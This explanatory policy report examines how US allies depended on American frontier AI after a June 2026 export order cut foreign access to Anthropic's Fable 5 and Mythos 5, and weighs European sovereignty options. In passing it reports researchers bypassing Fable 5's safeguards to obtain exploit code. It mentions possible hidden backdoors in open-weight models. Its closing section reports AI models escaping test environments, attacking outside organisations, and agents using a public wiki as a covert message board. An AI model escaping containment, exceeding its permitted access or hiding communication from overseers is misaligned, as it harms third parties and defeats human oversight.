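# How US allies respond when American control of advanced AI becomes political

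## How allies depend on American AI, and the June 2026 shutdown

A few companies in the United States and China make the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Businesses, hospitals and governments in countries allied with the United States rely heavily on the American models but rarely hold copies of them. Instead, their software sends requests over the internet to computers controlled by American companies. American law lets the US government restrict who may receive American technology. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to bar every foreign national from two new models made by Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. Customers in allied countries had no access to either model for the next 18 days.

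European officials had worried about such a "kill switch" for some time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) uses the term for the immediate remote suspension of all or part of a digital service. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said in an interview for Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" this dependence.

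### Five layers of dependence

How much an ally stands to lose depends on what it gets from the United States. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend asking which AI capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition that a country has or lacks. The layers that matter most here are chips, cloud computing, models reached over the internet, model weights and updates. Europe depends heavily on outside suppliers overall. Nolan cites official EU figures showing that suppliers outside the Union provide over 80% of the technology it uses and 70% of its cloud computing. He also cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

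A hypothetical bank in Frankfurt shows how the layers differ. Its software sorts customers' letters and flags suspicious payments, and it passes the hard cases to Anthropic's newest general model. The system switches to each new version automatically, so from 9 June 2026 it calls Fable 5. The bank could not have chosen Mythos, the stronger line with fewer restrictions. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described European banks as shut out of Mythos weeks before the June order.

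Chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The American firm NVIDIA designs the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan is central to making them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines for the most advanced production. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no actor in this chain is fully autonomous. If Washington stopped chip sales to Germany, the servers in the bank's own basement would keep running. The bank would feel the loss when it wanted to replace a failed machine or add capacity, so the damage would build up over months and years.

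Cloud computing means renting somebody else's computers. If a bank's American provider had to close its account, every system the bank runs there would stop at once, including those unrelated to AI, and moving them elsewhere would take far longer than a weekend. The French AI and Digital Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of cloud hosting and office software is unlikely, though it lists smaller cut-offs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order by President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since 2025, has lost access to American digital services. The council thinks using an American provider's data centre on French soil might give French negotiators some leverage but would not prevent a cut-off.

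Customers lose access fastest to a model they reach over the internet. The bank's software calls Fable 5 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday in Washington, which was 11:21 pm in Frankfurt. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, so the bank's requests would have begun to fail shortly before 1 am on Saturday, Frankfurt time. The bank would also have lost access if it had bought the model through an American cloud provider, because the order applied wherever a customer had bought it. Fable 5 had gone on sale through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds on the same day as through Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

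The effect on the bank depends on whether its software can fall back on another model. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and a bank that can switch to one of them loses little beyond some quality. Without a fallback, the hard cases wait until a person reads them. Even a working fallback may need approval. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to check validation procedures, data-handling limits and sector rules before moving work to another model. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the usual continuity plans did not cover this case, because the supplier had not failed and could not repair the fault.

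Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Fable 5, so the bank has no copy to run when the service ends. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so the bank could hold its own copy and keep running it even if an order forbade further publication. Running a copy is difficult when the model is large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the usual local choice as running limited models on conventional servers or sending data to an outside provider.

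Updates are the easiest layer to overlook because nothing breaks on the day they stop. *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes that a model that starts under national control can become dependent later through continuous updates, further training on user feedback and links to outside services. A bank that lost only its updates would still have a working model, but it would fall further behind each month. Security would probably suffer first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, so a defender without updates soon faces better-equipped attackers.

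### Export controls and deemed exports

An export control is a legal rule requiring a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute for technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The licence requirement applies to three kinds of event: exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

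Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country under the deemed-export rule, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. For example, if a California company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer who has no US permanent residence, that counts as exporting them to India.

This is why a delivered chip is harder to cut off than an online model. Once a chip is sold, its owner can run it without asking anyone. Every request to an online model runs on machines controlled by a company subject to American criminal law, and one instruction to that company ends the service everywhere.

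Owning chips gives a data centre only limited protection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule in force since 19 November 2026, under which a data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence if it uses advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies even if the data centre starts doing this after the chips are delivered. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries. Data centres that already serve such customers and do not obtain a licence within 90 days risk "future export restrictions", which would affect new shipments of chips but leave installed ones running.

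It is contested whether access to an online model is an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. A control on weights would fit the law best, but it would hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, might also fit, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A control on any use of the running model is the hardest to defend. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law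 to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed.

The government can argue that access to a model may hand over some of the underlying technology, because a rival laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a method known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make model access a controlled release.

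Legal doubt about the order did little to help allies in June, because Anthropic complied within hours. An American customer with employees in Canada filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

### From release to return, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release.

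Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, then found a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the official account, which was that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

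On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any export of the two models to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

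The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could be sure of complying only by blocking everyone. Checking customers' locations would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a German citizen working in New York on a temporary visa. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault.

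Lutnick formally cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The practical worry was the way around the safeguards, which Sacks likened to making a cyber weapon operable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released the same evening, Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any workaround. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

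These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The government's case is harder to assess, because the order contained no technical detail and Anthropic says officials at first offered only verbal evidence. Still, there was a flaw to fix, and Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

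Allies had no part in the June 2026 shutdown. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost Fable 5. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the EU negotiating with the White House instead of with Anthropic. G7 leaders discussed assured access for partners at their summit that month.

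Lutnick first relaxed the controls on Friday 26 June, when he allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so a French engineer at one of these companies could use Mythos 5 while the French government could not. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request and without any export order.

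On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded access to its most capable models before release, along with staff and computing power for testing.

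Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of the three big American clouds had to wait a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8, a trade-off that Anthropic and American officials had agreed on. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5, although the licence requirement had ended.

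### Politicised control, and the answers open to allies

A government politicises its control of a technology when it uses its legal power for ends other than the stated security purpose, or in a way that allies cannot predict or contest. People disagree about whether the June order meets either condition.

The evidence about the order's purpose is mixed. Anthropic and the administration were already in open conflict when the order came. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Critics saw it as punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables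 Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about national security. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes more generally that measures against AI risk can also serve as political leverage, so outsiders should examine them on more than technical grounds.

The case for the label is stronger on predictability. The government had published no criteria, gave allies no warning and made no exception for them. Defenders of the order can answer that a real emergency leaves no time for consultation, that American users lost the models too, and that the shutdown ended in less than three weeks. Allied governments could talk to Washington but had no procedure for challenging the decision, and a private customer brought the one early court challenge, in an American court.

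The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a state at the hub of a network cutting others off from it. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI and expect, as the theory predicts, that coercion will drive dependent countries to look for alternatives. Allied politicians began proposing alternatives within days of the shutdown.

Allies can build their own models. Politicians in several European countries called for faster development of European models, and many looked to Mistral, the French company that is the EU's most credible contender. The aim is a sovereign model, one that a state or its firms can run, change and keep running without another government's permission. Allies with large markets can also use their own laws to set the terms on which foreign suppliers operate there. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission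 had proposed a package of such measures, along with public money for chips and data centres. A third option is to stay with American suppliers and bargain with Washington for guarantees of access, as Brussels started to do that month. Allies can also pool their resources. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These are middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

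## The case for allies building their own models

Supporters argue that no hospital, ministry or army should depend on a model that another government can switch off within hours. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told reporters on his way to the G7 summit that the June shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

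The European Commission had made much the same case nine days before the shutdown. In *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned against relying on outsiders for the technology that hospitals, power grids and security services need to function. The Commission's draft law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), explains that the largest cloud providers are subject to foreign laws that can reach data held in Europe, and that "unilateral decisions" taken abroad could interrupt their services. The market has not solved the problem. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, despite the home-grown cloud projects that followed the 2013 surveillance disclosures. A legal commentary on Mondaq observed that the shutdown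 gave the Commission's agenda "a salience that no policy communication could have manufactured".

The argument is strongest for services that matter most in a crisis. The Commission wants the cloud and AI systems behind emergency management, civil protection and disaster response to have a suitable degree of independence from foreign control. An army has even more reason to want this, because it would need its models most during a war or a standoff, when Washington might object to how an ally was using them, and it could not wait 18 days for the disagreement to end. Supporters can also point to earlier cases of allies building what they could not reliably get from the United States, such as the British atomic bomb and Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system.

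Another argument for allied models is that they would give customers bargaining power. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, criticizes the idea that America should build the models while Europe supplies the factories. A model that helps run a factory takes in the company's processes, trade secrets, contracts and prices on computers belonging to an American cloud provider. Once the factory depends on that model, its owner has no alternative. Caffarra expects the supplier to end up with most of the gains, whatever the original contract promised, and thinks this has already happened to Europe with search engines and app stores. If she is right, a European model would help even companies that preferred an American one, because they could get better terms if they were able to switch.

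Supporters mean different things by sovereignty, though. Carney asked for access, which a country could also get by buying from several suppliers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wants "ownership of models, data, and local compute", which Cohere sells. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that there was general anxiety in Europe and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

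### What is proposed, committed and spent

Most of the money in the EU's plans is a target. *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, an extra €120 billion for chips, €100 billion shared among cloud services, AI and the gigafactories, and €2 billion over seven years for open-source software. The Commission hopes that a smaller amount of public money will persuade private investors to provide most of this. The main source of public money would be a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has yet to adopt.

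The package also contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Chips Act. Both need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reported that Parliament debated the package on 16 June. The Cloud and AI Development Act would mainly make data centres easier to build. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits in designated zones. The Commission could also designate "frontier AI priority projects", and the Act would support giving them public computing time. The Act itself brings little money, and running it would take 25 staff, only 10 of them new.

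The plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models, is further along. The EU adopted the legal framework for supporting them at the beginning of 2026 and opened bidding on 30 July for up to seven sites. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The advertised total is €30 billion. About €10 billion would be public money, and the Commission would like private investors to supply the rest, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

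Only €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states must at least match it. A further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. So the firm public money comes to about €2 billion, or 7% of the advertised total.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies raise the money to build the sites themselves, and the EU and participating states promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion. The EU's promise cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so with matching money from the states, public buyers would cover roughly a third of that cost. Having a guaranteed customer should make it easier for the companies to borrow.

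The EU has spent nothing on gigafactory computing so far. Bids were originally due on 12 November, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The organisers extended the deadline a week before that date, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU is the joint body through which the EU and its member states run public supercomputers. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed a procurement agreement with it. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

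The EU supports the training of models separately, through its Frontier AI Initiative. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative as a way to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance for highly capable models. The European Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* lists a planned grant, in the 2027 round of the EU's research programme, that would pay for training a frontier model.

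In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to fund a single project (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On 19 June, a week after the shutdown began, it chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA is to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*.

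Politicians mention Mistral, a private company that the French government champions, more often than any of these programmes. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics elsewhere in the EU think one national champion is a narrow basis for a continent's plans. Choosing an Italian-led consortium for the Grand Challenge slightly reduces the reliance on one company.

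Canada announced its own plan, AI for All, in early June. Canada wants to help other middle powers and friendly countries create a rival to the dominant AI companies, so the plan overlaps with the idea of pooled projects between states. It could build on Cohere, a Canadian company that bought the German AI firm Aleph Alpha earlier in 2026. Cohere cofounder Aidan Gomez said before the G7 meeting that he hoped to extend the company's partnerships from Canada and Germany to every G7 country.

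### How far Europe is from the frontier

European officials acknowledge that European models are well behind the best American ones. In a June report to the European Parliament, the European Commission expected businesses and public authorities to "continue to rely on US AI providers" while European companies struggled to work at the frontier, according to the Associated Press. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, describes Europe as "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026).

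The EUROPA project gives some idea of how far Europe is from the frontier. When the Commission announced the winner in June, it called 400 billion parameters a scale "associated with the world's most advanced AI systems". A month later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has seven times as many parameters. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to quality, because a smaller model with better training can beat a larger one. But EUROPA still has to produce its model, and other developers will have improved theirs by the time it does.

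Computing power is a harder limit. Snabe puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at under 5%, while Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 90%. EUROPA will get only a small part of Europe's share. The Commission expects the seven gigafactories, with at least 600,000 chips between them, to more than double the power of the EU's existing network of 19 public AI data centres. If so, the existing network is equivalent to no more than roughly 600,000 new chips, and EUROPA's 2.5% of it to about 15,000, a fifth of the number planned for the smallest gigafactory.

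Snabe wants Europe to hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, which would more than triple its share. If world capacity doubles by then, Europe will need more than six times what it has today, and the gigafactories would only somewhat more than double its public capacity. Because the amount Europe needs depends on how much the rest of the world builds, the American research organisation RAND advised the Commission to set its targets as a percentage of global capacity instead of comparing them with what Europe already has. Snabe's target follows that advice, but the Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple Europe's own data centres, which would leave its share unchanged if the rest of the world tripled too.

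Electricity makes the gap more expensive to close. It can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to the Commission report sent to Parliament in June. Running costs therefore stay higher in Europe even after someone has paid for the building and chips.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a project that cost €1 billion in July 2026, when the gigafactory bidding opened, would cost more than €6 billion in January 2028, when the EU's next budget begins. A follower can copy methods that others paid to discover, so catching up should cost less than leading. Even so, the same money will buy a much smaller project, relative to the frontier, in 2028 than it would now.

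Europe would still need American chips, such as Nvidia's. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the equipment in the gigafactories will come from the United States. Installed chips keep working after a cut-off, so the risk is mainly during construction, when Washington could refuse to license a delivery, and it returns when the chips need replacing.

Work on European replacements is at an early stage. Chips JU, the EU's semiconductor partnership with member states and industry, has a programme for European AI chips with about €140 million of EU money, or up to €280 million once member states add their share. That is around 6% of the cost of one gigafactory. The programme's first projects start in early 2027 and will build demonstrators. Buyers would install prototype systems later. Snabe has recommended that Europe set up its own chip design house.

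American companies may also become some of the gigafactories' largest customers. The tender allows the big global cloud providers to act as anchor customers, meaning buyers whose large early contracts make a site financially viable. The services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", though bidders must explain how they would bring in more European customers over time. Open Future thinks the companies with enough demand to support sites this large will probably include the ones Europe wants to depend on less. Public authorities would still get their guaranteed share of the computing time, but how much of the rest would serve European developers depends on European demand.

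Snabe gave von der Leyen his recommendations on 30 November 2026 and wrote that Europe had "around 12 to 18 months" to gain momentum. He had planned to deliver a report in March 2027, but AI was developing too fast to wait. He wants Europe to be among the leaders in responsible industrial AI, meaning its use in areas such as health and transport. That is a narrower goal than matching American models, which the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) suggests. He thinks Europe can still do well at applying AI even though it is far behind in developing it. He recommends European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

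Snabe's window closes between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The second deadline for gigafactory bids falls two months into it, and the EU's further €4 billion cannot arrive before 2028. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the document containing his recommendations as a non-binding roadmap.

### Does Europe need a frontier model?

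Much of the disagreement about building is about whether an ally needs the most capable models or only good ones. The scenario *Europe 2031* gives the bleakest answer, imagining a Europe that loses access to frontier models and becomes an economic wasteland within five years. It warns of a continent "economically and politically sidelined". According to Caffarra, it proposes offering the big American cloud companies energy and easier permits for data centres in Europe in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models.

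*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) also treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. Europe could either secure access to foreign models or develop its own, and the paper concentrates on foreign access "because of the extremely high costs" of a successful European project. The experts who wrote it had no funding or direction from any government or company, and contributors did not have to agree with all of it. RAND similarly recommended that Europe build infrastructure other countries need and use it to negotiate continued access.

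So the June shutdown does not by itself settle whether allies should build their own models. *Europe 2031*, the experts and RAND all take the danger of losing access seriously but still put access to foreign models first. The Centre for Future Generations draws the opposite conclusion from the same high costs. Because the cost of entry rises every year, it wants the EU to act urgently, before it becomes prohibitive, and later hand the resulting companies to private investors. It also suggests bringing in Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

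Caffarra disputes that Europe must accept almost any terms to get the newest American models. She agrees that Europe needs far more computing capacity, and probably more energy than it has planned for. But she asks why American cloud companies should build essential infrastructure, and why Europe's economy should run only on American models. Open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have narrowed the gap with the best American systems, so a company that loses access to the newest American model can fall back on one of them.

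Each side is right about some of the needs of the bank in Frankfurt. A European model a year or so behind the best would sort customers' letters well enough, and it would protect the bank against a complete cut-off, which is the danger the Commission describes. But if the bank used an older model to defend its network, it may miss flaws that attackers find with a newer one. The programmes the EU has already started could produce a model that keeps essential services running, but matching the American frontier would take far more money and computing power than the EU has committed.

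### Running Chinese open-weight models

An ally that wants a capable model soon can download one more cheaply than it can build one. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and companies in Europe and the United States have started to use them widely, as Caffarra notes. Even the European alternative may rest partly on Chinese models. Caffarra links to a *South China Morning Post* article on the "Mistral paradox", the reliance of Europe's push for sovereignty on the Chinese developer Z.ai.

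Running a model is far cheaper than building one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes. Recent Nvidia data centre chips hold roughly 140 to 290 gigabytes each, so one copy needs about 10 to 20 chips. A service with many users needs more copies, but a large bank or a ministry could afford this. The smallest gigafactory, by comparison, needs 75,000 chips.

A downloaded copy removes the dependence that caused the trouble in June. An order like the one Anthropic received could not shut the copy off, and the copy would count as a sovereign model. Both are true only if it runs on the owner's machines or those of a provider outside American and Chinese control. A European company that used the Chinese developer's online service would send its data to that developer, and the service could stop as suddenly as Fable 5 did.

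Dependence on American chips stays the same. The US rule on data centres that took effect in November targets those that supply computing to companies headquartered in China, so it should not affect a European bank running a Chinese model for its own purposes. Washington could still tighten chip exports for other reasons.

Relying on Moonshot AI's models creates a new dependence on China for the next version. The company could stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could tell it to. This is a realistic worry because Beijing has already restricted supplies of minerals that the technology industry needs. Users would then keep the models they had but get no newer ones, and Europe would be no closer to knowing how to make its own.

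Users also have to trust a model whose training they did not see. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a particular phrase appears, and testing only reduces the risk. Political distortion is easier to spot. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may avoid or distort subjects such as Taiwan. An owner can retrain the model to correct this. The problem matters a good deal for a school, a broadcaster or a foreign ministry, though it may hardly matter for sorting a bank's letters.

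These risks make a Chinese model better as a stopgap than as a permanent foundation, at least for public services. A ministry could run one now, keep it away from its most sensitive work, and design its systems so that the model can be replaced later. EUROPA's model will also be open for anyone to download. If it is good enough, switching to it would mostly mean testing it and adjusting the software around it.

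## The case for allies relying on their own laws

Europe is a long way from having its own frontier model, but it already has a law that applies to models built elsewhere. Supporters of relying on that law point to the EU's market of about 450 million residents. A company that wants to sell to them must follow EU rules whoever governs in Washington. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the "Brussels effect". Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, says it worked very well for privacy, consumer protection and competition policy because companies wanted access to Europe's customers.

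European rules spread abroad when a company finds it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate European product. Frontier models fit this pattern only partly. A developer trains a model once, so if European law requires more careful testing, customers in Canada and Japan benefit too. Rules on access are less likely to spread, because a company can offer a model in one region and not in another at little cost.

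Smaller allies have less to bargain with. South Korea's AI law has been in force since January 2026, but a company that disliked it would lose far less by leaving South Korea than by leaving the EU.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), any company that offers one in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

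Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. These are risks that arise from the most powerful capabilities and could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing.

Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. These tests should find methods like the one Amazon's researchers used to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission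 that enforces these rules.

The Act leaves open how to do all this, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while other companies must convince the Commission in some other way.

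The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had said before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). No leading Chinese developer is on the list, so a ministry that runs Kimi K3 is using a model whose maker, Moonshot AI, has not signed.

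### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers over new models began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a further year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Enforcement normally starts with a letter asking a developer for its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance, with a deadline, under Article 91. The Commission can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the testers ask for access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model. It also lets the Commission tell the company to switch off any logging that would show what the testers did.

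If the tests raise a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, or to restrict its sale in the EU. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company. If the company offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A company that refuses any of this risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading or incomplete answer to the first letter. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase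 the fine. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with an American order that gave no technical detail.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. To the bank in Frankfurt, this would feel much like the June shutdown, but the bank could read the law the Commission relied on, and the developer could challenge the decision in a European court.

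A recall works best on models that customers use over the internet. The Commission could stop Moonshot AI from offering Kimi K3 in the EU, but it would struggle to retrieve the copies that European companies had already downloaded. Having their own copies protects those companies from an American order, but it also makes European law harder to enforce.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

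The Commission first used its powers at the end of August, when it sent requests to more than 30 developers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that one set of questions covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the Commission, and both had just had serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission received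 an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

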